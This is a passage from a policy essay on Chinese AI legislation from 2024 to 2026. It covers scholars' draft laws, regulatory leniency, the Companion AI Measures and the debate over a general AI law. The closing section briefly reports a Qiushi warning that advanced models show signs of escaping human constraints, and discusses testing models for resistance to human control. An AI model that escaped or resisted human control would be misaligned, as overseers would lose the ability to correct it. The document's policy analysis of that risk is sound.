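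The CASS draft puts tolerance into practice through duties on officials. Under the State Council's 2019 business regulations, officials were to leave new businesses enough room, but the regulations did not specify how. The CASS draft would require the regulator to publish a list of minor breaches and run a sandbox, so a firm could point to a specific duty the regulator had failed to carry out. Under Article 69, a firm that has broken the law "should" also be exempt from administrative punishment once its compliance system passes an evaluation, and the article sets no limit on how serious the breach can be. This is hard to reconcile with Article 62, under which the regulator is to weigh severity and damage when it sets a fine.

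The group had produced version 2.0 by May 2024, and Zhou Hui describes it as lighter. Providers outside the negative list would file only if they had more than a certain number of users, and firms that only did research would not file at all. The drafters chose a single list over several grades of risk because they feared unclear grades would raise costs and leave firms unsure of their position. Shenzhen's experience makes this worry reasonable, though a list that officials can revise also creates some uncertainty.

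The draft law by Zhang Linghan and colleagues would not require a permit unless another law did. It defines critical AI as AI used in critical infrastructure, AI with a major effect on people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain size or level of use. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which others build products.) Developers and providers of critical AI would need a dedicated security team, a named person in charge, a yearly risk assessment and an emergency plan. If critical AI harmed someone, its provider would have to prove it was not at fault, whereas providers of other AI would be liable only if they had failed in their duties under the law.

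Article 41 of this draft comes closest to turning the principle into a rule that a court could apply. It requires a firm's safety measures to suit the size and probability of the risk, the state of the technology and the cost. This resembles Liu Quan's proportionality test but applies to firms rather than regulators.

However, Article 95 leaves a large gap in the scheme by excluding scientific research and free open-source AI from the law. A foundation model big enough to count as critical would escape all these duties if its developer released it as free open source. Han Xuzhi (韩旭至), one of the drafters, defends the exemption by arguing that open-source developers can't really control what others do with their models, and that extra duties would damage an important part of the industry. The first point is true, but it could also be a reason for more testing before release.

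### Whether China needs one AI law

In May 2024 a Beihang University journal published *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* ("An AI law: necessity and feasibility"), a symposium by Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan and colleagues (杨建军, 张凌寒, 2024). The contributors largely favoured a law, which is unsurprising because six of the eight had helped write the March draft and a seventh was Zhou Hui.

Zhou Hui argued that the existing rules rank too low in the legal hierarchy and are too limited in scope and in the tools they give regulators. Cheng Ying (程莹), who works at a research academy under the industry ministry, reported that companies found it hard to tell where the assessment of a model ended and the ethics review began, and that small firms often knew little about the rules. Treating all firms alike can therefore favour large ones. Cheng wanted a law to unify the reviews and exempt small firms from some duties.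 Cheng also described the approach as agile because it supervises systems while they are in use and is lenient with firms that correct problems afterwards.

Zhang Linghan argued most directly for tolerance, describing China as a "leading catcher-up" in AI and saying the law should lighten providers' duties to leave them room for error. Zhang used a line from a speech by Premier Li Qiang that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity. Zhao Jingwu and Zhou Ruijue (赵精武, 周瑞珏) complained that risk prevention had become the standard way of thinking about AI law, when promoting innovation should come first.

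Yang Jianjun, by contrast, wanted to prohibit some uses of AI, including judging people from their faces or fingerprints, and to prevent systems from scoring individuals or detecting emotions at work and in education. The draft Yang had co-written two months earlier is milder, presumably because Yang did not persuade the rest of the group or did not try. It would allow AI in social credit scoring if the scoring did not infringe people's rights, and biometric recognition if there was a specific purpose and sufficient need.

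Zheng Zhifeng (郑志峰), also one of the drafters, supported a law but thought it could not settle everything. Lawyers had not agreed on who owns data, for example, and self-driving cars raise questions about accidents, while image generators raise them about copyright. Zheng thought a general law should leave such matters open and refer to other laws. Critics of a single law start from much the same facts. Ding Xiaodong (丁晓东) argued in 2024 for first making rules for particular sectors and uses, and considering a unified law later.

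Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (徐伟, 张丽梅, 2024), in *人工智能立法* ("AI legislation"), try to satisfy both sides by proposing a general law for the common rules and separate rules for fields such as medicine, finance and transport. This would suit Zheng, but it answers Ding less well, because if officials write the general law first, they will not yet have learned much from the sectors.

Xu and Zhang Limei are better known here for warning against 泛安全化, treating everything as a security matter. They fear that lawmakers who try to guard against every danger will stifle the industry, and they cite the European Union's AI Act as the example to avoid. They argue that the EU can accept strict rules because it mostly imports AI, while China is trying to catch up with the United States. They also say that China's internal market is too small to make strict rules work, which is an odd claim given its population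 of 1.4 billion. Their reading of the EU law is rather stretched too, since they suggest that its ban on subconscious manipulation could cover ordinary shopping recommendations, but the ban applies only where the manipulation causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

They also give the opposite warning, that too much tolerance can let dangers build up until nobody can reverse them. Their solution is to grade each use by its setting and change the grade as things change. A self-driving system might start as high-risk and become low-risk once the technology and roads improve. This is a sensible way to combine tolerance with agility, as long as regulators can also raise a system's risk grade. Regulators would mostly face pressure to lower it, since firms benefit from a lower grade and the people at risk often don't know about it.

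### Joining soft law to hard law

Zeng Xiong, Liang Zheng and Zhang Hui (曾雄, 梁正, 张辉, 2024), in *人工智能软法治理的优化进路* ("Improving the soft-law governance of AI"), focus more on which kind of rule to use. The state enforces hard law, but it takes too long to write and revise to be agile. Soft law, which consists of standards, guidelines and pledges that the state does not enforce, is quick and easy to change, but companies can ignore it. Megvii, Tencent and Alibaba all set up AI ethics committees, but Zeng, Liang and Zhang could not find a published review case or transparency report from any of them.

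Soft law can also let firms cooperate on rules at the public's expense, which is a risk in agile governance generally. In a clear case from July 2023, sixteen carmakers signed an industry pledge not to disrupt the market with "abnormal prices". People pointed out that this looked like an agreement to restrict price competition, and the industry association withdrew the clause as contrary to the spirit of the Anti-Monopoly Law.

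Zeng and colleagues would therefore connect industry codes and technical standards to law. Officials would review the codes for legality, laws would refer to the standards, and codes that had worked would become binding. Firms could have outsiders audit their compliance, and those that followed the codes might receive lighter penalties, an idea close to Article 93 of the March draft.

Zeng and colleagues' diagnosis of soft law is convincing, but their case against hard law is weaker. The CAC and its partners took only three months to turn the April 2023 draft into a binding rule, and they changed it considerably in that time. The delay that Zeng and colleagues describe applies much more to statutes. Their remedy also has a drawback, since a standard becomes harder to change once a law depends on it.

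### Leniency now and trouble later

Angela Zhang criticizes the policy as a whole. She argues that leniency could give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over competitors abroad. The EU was about to allow fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, and American firms faced lawsuits over copyright, privacy and defamation. Chinese courts, meanwhile, were helping their own industry. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court gave copyright protection to an image a user had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion, and the presiding judge said this would encourage people to use AI in creative work.

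She also wrote that nobody had yet used the recent AI rules to hold a Chinese AI firm responsible for an infringement, which was already slightly out of date. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court, relying partly on the Generative AI Measures, found a company liable for offering a service that generated pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman. The court awarded only 10,000 yuan, so the case does little to disprove her point about leniency.

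She thinks the advantage may not last. Firms that expand abroad must follow foreign rules anyway, and large numbers of AI-made images could discourage the human artists whose work the models need for training. The larger danger is regulatory lag, in which officials who have promised growth may notice a problem late and then reverse course abruptly, as she says they did with Covid-19 and the property market. Regulation of peer-to-peer lending followed a similar pattern.

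Zhang Linghan would presumably answer that falling behind is dangerous too, which is a fair reply to a proposal for strict rules on everything but doesn't address the specific gaps Angela Zhang identifies. Security assessments concentrate on a model's output, and she finds that they neglect other kinds of safety. Ethics reviews depend heavily on institutions policing themselves. Baidu's founder, Robin Li, counted 238 large models in China in January 2024, of which only about 40 had approval. Some of the rest may not have needed it, since the Measures don't cover internal and business uses, but an accident in those uses might have nothing to do with banned content.

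Her prediction of accidents was still unconfirmed in 2024, and she based it more on China's record in other crises than on evidence from AI. Both scholars' drafts would close part of the gap, because they cover developers and business services as well as chatbots for the public. The March draft would still leave out free open-source models, however large.

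## Small rules first or one AI law, 2025 to 2026

Neither of the scholars' drafts had become law by the end of 2025, and the agencies were still regulating AI one application at a time. Officials call this "small, fast, flexible" legislation (小快灵立法), meaning short rules made quickly for specific problems. The phrase describes the form of a rule, while inclusive and prudent regulation concerns how much the rule permits, and a rule of any length can be strict or lenient.

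The idea predates its use in AI law. In a November 2020 speech to a Party conference on the rule of law, Xi Jinping said that lawmakers could produce some "big" laws but should also produce small, fast, flexible ones. The national legislature's leaders first approved its 2021 work plan later that month. The plan opens by endorsing the speech, so the legislature probably began using the phrase around then.

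In *Progressive AI regulation*, Zhang Linghan (2026) describes three features of the approach as agencies apply it to AI. It is problem-driven, responding to "concrete and observable risks, rather than hypothetical future scenarios". It is application-oriented, dealing more with how people use a technology than with its design. It is also iterative, with each rule building on earlier ones. For example, a 2022 rule made providers label realistic fake images, audio and video, and in 2025 the agencies expanded that duty into separate measures with their own national standards.

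Zhang Linghan, who helped write the March 2024 draft law, still expects these rules to lead to a more comprehensive law. This is fairly consistent with Zhang's 2024 article on what kind of AI law China needs, which favoured a statute of general provisions that lawmakers would complete step by step.

### The companion AI rules

The clearest recent example is the rules on companion AI, services that imitate a person's character and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. The CAC published a draft for consultation on 27 December 2025. It and four other agencies issued the final Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services (the Companion AI Measures) 104 days later, on 10 April 2026, compared with 93 days for the Generative AI Measures. The new rules took effect on 15 July, according to Chen (2026), in *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive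 Services*.

Under the Measures, providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and they need a guardian's consent to offer any other companion service to a child under 14. They must tell users they are dealing with an AI, remind them about the time after every two hours of continuous use, and stop promptly when a user asks to leave. If a user is clearly in danger of self-harm, the provider must step in and alert a guardian or emergency contact. Providers may not aim to make users dependent or replace their social lives. They also need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from conversations.

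A provider must carry out a safety assessment when it launches a service, and again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. It sends the report to the provincial CAC office, and app stores must check that the assessment exists. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that providers must also keep following the earlier rules on algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. Regulating through successive rules therefore leaves a small company with many rules to read.

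The penalties are light. The agencies brought back the fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan that they had dropped from the Generative AI Measures, and set fines of 100,000 to 200,000 yuan for breaches that harm someone's life or health. They could hardly set higher fines, because a 2021 State Council notice caps fines in departmental rules at these levels unless the State Council approves more. The scholars' drafts could propose far larger fines because they were written as national laws.

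Article 3 of the final text keeps "inclusive and prudent" alongside "classified and graded" regulation. The agencies added that development and security matter equally, and removed a phrase from the draft about preventing "abuse and loss of control" (防止滥用失控). They also narrowed the scope to continuing emotional interaction, which excludes ordinary customer service, work assistants and study tools. Under Article 28, the CAC will promote an AI sandbox and encourage providers to test products there, but the article provides no relief from liability.

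On 3 June the CAC's legal bureau published an explainer on the Measures. Trivium China's *CAC pursues "small, fast, flexible" approach to AI regulation* (2026) reports that the bureau used it to insist again on this approach.

The speed of the response depends on the starting date. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (董慧娟, 汪彬, 2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* ("Precise regulation of anthropomorphic AI services and how to achieve it"), recall the suicide of a 14-year-old in Florida in February 2024 after long use of a companion chatbot. In June 2025 Chinese media reported that a companion app, Zhumengdao (筑梦岛), had led a ten-year-old girl to harm herself. The Measures took effect 13 months after those reports and 29 months after the death in Florida. That is still quick compared with passing a statute, but the 104-day figure makes a system that waits for visible harm look faster than it is.

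The agencies were also working on related rules. Duan Zhichao, Wang Yuting and colleagues (段志超, 王雨婷, 2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* ("Regulatory themes and compliance boundaries for human-like AI"), list three other documents from the same few weeks: measures on AI ethics review, a standards framework for humanoid robots and a draft on digital humans. They see all four as layers of one framework, though a company that makes talking robots might find the layers harder to tell apart.

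### Unclear scope and unclear responsibility

Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin accept inclusive and prudent regulation, but find that the Measures state it in Article 3 and don't develop it in enough detail. They propose "precise regulation" (精准监管), with duties that fit the risk of each service and user.

Dong and Wang's first complaint is that "emotional interaction" is too vague. They would exclude customer service and teaching software, which the final text largely does already. Mixed uses are harder to classify. Someone may confide every night in an assistant sold for office work, and it is unclear whether the product's purpose or its actual use should determine if it counts as emotional interaction. Dong and Wang suggest asking whether the exchange continues over time, adapts to the individual, extends to comfort or companionship, and serves a relationship more than a task. These tests would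 help, but a service need not meet all four, so officials would still have considerable discretion.

A second problem is who counts as a provider, since the agencies deleted the draft's definition and did not replace it. A small app may rent its model from a large developer, and the Measures do not settle which duties the developer has. Dong and Wang would usually limit a model supplier's duties to general matters such as lawful training and basic security, but would add responsibility if the supplier knew or should have known about a risky use. This could reward suppliers for not asking how their models are used, which is presumably why Dong and Wang also want them to watch for obviously dangerous uses.

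Lawyers also differ on whether the rules cover foreign companies. Jia Weiheng and Long Jiwei (贾维恒, 龙继伟, 2026), commenting on the draft, thought its wording could cover services offered into China from abroad. Latham & Watkins thinks the final rules are unlikely to apply to such services.

The third complaint is that the Measures identify vulnerable users only by age. Dong and Wang would add people with mental illness or intellectual disabilities, and would test users before they start highly immersive functions such as a customised romantic partner. They recognise the danger in this, since companion apps would then collect health information about people who may struggle to protect it. Article 13 already protects users of any age in a crisis, but only after the provider notices the crisis.

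They also say that when safety and growth cannot be reconciled in companion services, safety should come first. Article 3 has no rule for resolving such a conflict.

### The plans for a general law

Jia and Long noted that the draft had to rest on general statutes, such as the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law, because China had no AI law. The legislature partly filled the gap by amending the Cybersecurity Law, with effect from 1 January 2026. The new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to improving ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. Agencies can cite the article, but it sets no specific duties for firms and gives injured users no new legal claim.

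On 11 May 2026 the State Council and the legislature both published plans that mention an AI law. *Legal Daily* (法治日报, 2026) quotes both plans in *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法* ("China proposes faster legislation for the healthy development of AI"). The State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation" on AI, along with rules on important uses and on shared elements such as data and computing power. The legislature's 2026 work plan, which its leaders had revised in April, was more cautious. The legislature asked the responsible bodies to speed up their research and drafting, but said the timing of any review would depend on circumstances.

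In November 2026, the ifeng article "China fits AI with a 'safety valve'" reported that the National Development and Reform Commission had again promised faster AI legislation, as well as safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. No official draft of a general AI law seems to have been published by early December.

### Whether to wait

In 2024, the editors of the Beihang symposium described support for faster AI legislation as the mainstream view among scholars. By 2026, scholars could cite several years of small rules as a reason either to pass an AI law soon or to wait.

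Zhi Zhenfeng (支振锋), a researcher at CASS, favors waiting before passing a single AI law. Zhi told *Legal Daily* that separate rules suit AI because its uses differ so much, and that court cases and local experiments can supply experience for a later law. In Zhi's view, that law should come once lawmakers understand how AI develops, understand its uses and the industry, and have a firm grasp of existing rules and regulatory practice.

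The conditions are reasonable, but Zhi does not say how to tell when they have been met. The first may become harder to meet as systems improve. Zhi also wants to move algorithm registration, transparency and security assessments to a higher legal rank in the next three to five years. This would give much of the current system a statutory basis even if the general law came later.

Dai Xin (戴昕), vice-dean of Peking University's law school, told the same newspaper that the law should be a framework with two layers. One would identify the values and interests that everyone in the industry has to consider, and the other would set out which body decides each kind of question and by what procedure. Lawmakers could pass such a law before they understand every use of AI, and it would become outdated more slowly than one full of technical definitions. But it could achieve little if they listed values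 without changing the present division of powers. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) merged the two interviews without identifying the speakers, which hides the difference between them.

Chen Jidong (陈吉栋, 2026) titled an article *制定即消亡?* ("Enactment, then obsolescence?"), referring to the fear that a law will quickly become outdated. This fear is strongest for a statute that defines particular technologies or sets numerical thresholds, and weaker for rules on who must investigate an accident or pay for the damage. Small rules can become outdated too, and agencies may be slow to replace them. For example, the Generative AI Measures were still "interim" three years after they took effect.

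### What the law should aim for

Yang Dong and Liu Zhao (2025), in *Coding the law for smart governance*, call inclusive and prudent regulation a cornerstone of China's approach to the digital economy. Their examples are the 2022 amendment to the Anti-Monopoly Law, which added encouraging innovation to the law's aims, and the regulation of "choose one of two" deals. The long delay over Alibaba makes the second example awkward. For large AI models, they want closer scrutiny of training data, decisions and fairness, but not uniform rules, which leaves most of the difficult choices open.

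Wang Yi (王怡, 2026), in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* ("Rebuilding the purpose of AI legislation around trustworthiness"), thinks this sort of balancing is unproductive. Scholars keep assigning weights to efficiency, safety and innovation, although nobody knows which problems the technology will solve by itself. Wang Yi wants one AI law with trust as its purpose. Users would get explanations they can understand and a way to challenge decisions, and firms would get stable rules. It would also reduce the overlaps and conflicting definitions that come with separate laws.

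Wang Yi's liability proposals are more concrete. A developer would have to disprove fault for harm that arose in design. Once a system was serving the public, its operator would usually be liable regardless of fault. These rules would give an injured user much more than the Companion AI Measures do.

Trust works less well as the overall aim. Wang Yi proposes that regulators measure users' trust, partly through surveys, and supervise trusted companies more lightly. But the users who trust a companion AI service most may be the ones who depend on it too much. The proposal also still involves balancing, because it sorts systems into high, medium and low risk and then adjusts the rules to each setting.

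Ling Bin and Ma Runyi (凌斌, 马润艺, 2025) compare countries in *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管* ("Paternalistic prevention, night-watchman oversight and partner-type regulation"). They describe the European Union as a cautious parent and the United States as a night watchman that mostly acts after problems arise. China and Britain practise "partner-type" regulation (伴侣型监管), in which the state supports companies and watches them closely, using specialised rules and existing agencies. The state and the companies are not equal partners, and Ling and Ma say they are not ranking the models. They also say China may enforce rules loosely for a time to help a technology, then tighten enforcement, as with self-driving cars, which cities tested before Beijing wrote a local regulation. That is a fair description of how tolerance often works, though companies might not be able to predict when enforcement will tighten.

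In *中国人工智能立法* ("China's AI legislation"), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, Sun Xiaoxia (孙笑侠, 2026) would start with how well a system suits its task. Sun separates what a system can do (能) from how well it understands and judges (智), and sees high capability with poor judgement as the dangerous combination, especially in serious work. Courts and schools should put human judgement before efficiency. Systems used in medicine and driving should meet strict standards for both capability and judgement. Media and industry can put efficiency first, within limits such as copyright and labour protection.

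This explains why the same model can be harmless in a game and dangerous in a hospital. Companion AI is a difficult case for the scheme because it looks like entertainment until a user is in crisis. A regulator would have to decide which task the system was really performing, much as it would under Dong and Wang's test.

### Harm that cannot be reversed

None of these proposals deals well with irreversible harm. If a companion app keeps people online too long, the CAC can order reminders and improve the rule later, but it cannot correct a rule after a disaster that removes human control over AI.

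In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?". It warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, a very rapid increase in AI abilities, could threaten human survival. "Trump on superintelligence", a LessWrong post from the same month, quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calling this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

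The scholars discussed here wrote before the essay appeared, so none of them answers it directly. Zhang Linghan's account is the most vulnerable to its argument, because it counts waiting for observable risks as a strength. Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026) observes that the wider effects of many new things become visible only after about ten years. This delay is a good reason to keep revising a rule, but waiting for observable risks could also make the first rule very late.

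Zhi's nearest answer is to use existing assessments and filings to maintain a minimum level of safety while the general law is postponed. These checks do happen before some harm is visible. But the Companion AI Measures direct assessors to examine matters such as training data, user crises and complaints, and do not mention whether a model might resist human control. Wang Yi defines safety as a state in which risks are controllable and losses can be remedied, a definition that does not cover irreversible losses.

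Sun argues most directly against acting on fears of this kind. Sun writes that people who expect job losses, privacy leaks and superintelligence to arrive together commit a fallacy, because several events are less likely to happen together than any one of them alone. The logic is right, but it doesn't address the worry that at least one of them will happen. If five independent dangers each had a 5% chance of happening, the chance of all five would be about 0.00003%, while the chance of at least one would be about 23%. The second figure would matter more if any one of the dangers were irreversible.

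*论人工智能立法的基本路径* ("The basic path of AI legislation"), a 2024 article by Lin Huanmin (林洹民), recognises part of the problem. Lin criticises risk management for letting damage happen, and recommends sandboxes and other experiments for AI applications. A sandbox is useful if the regulator can contain and end the trial, but it offers much less protection against a model that others can copy, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

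Supporters of small rules could reply that dangerous behaviour in tests is an observable risk. If the signs described in *Qiushi* are real, regulators could write a short rule requiring developers to test advanced models for loss of control, without waiting for an accident. They could probably do so within months. But under the Administrative Licensing Law, ministries cannot create a licence through a departmental rule, so a formal requirement to get approval before release would have to come from the State Council or the legislature.
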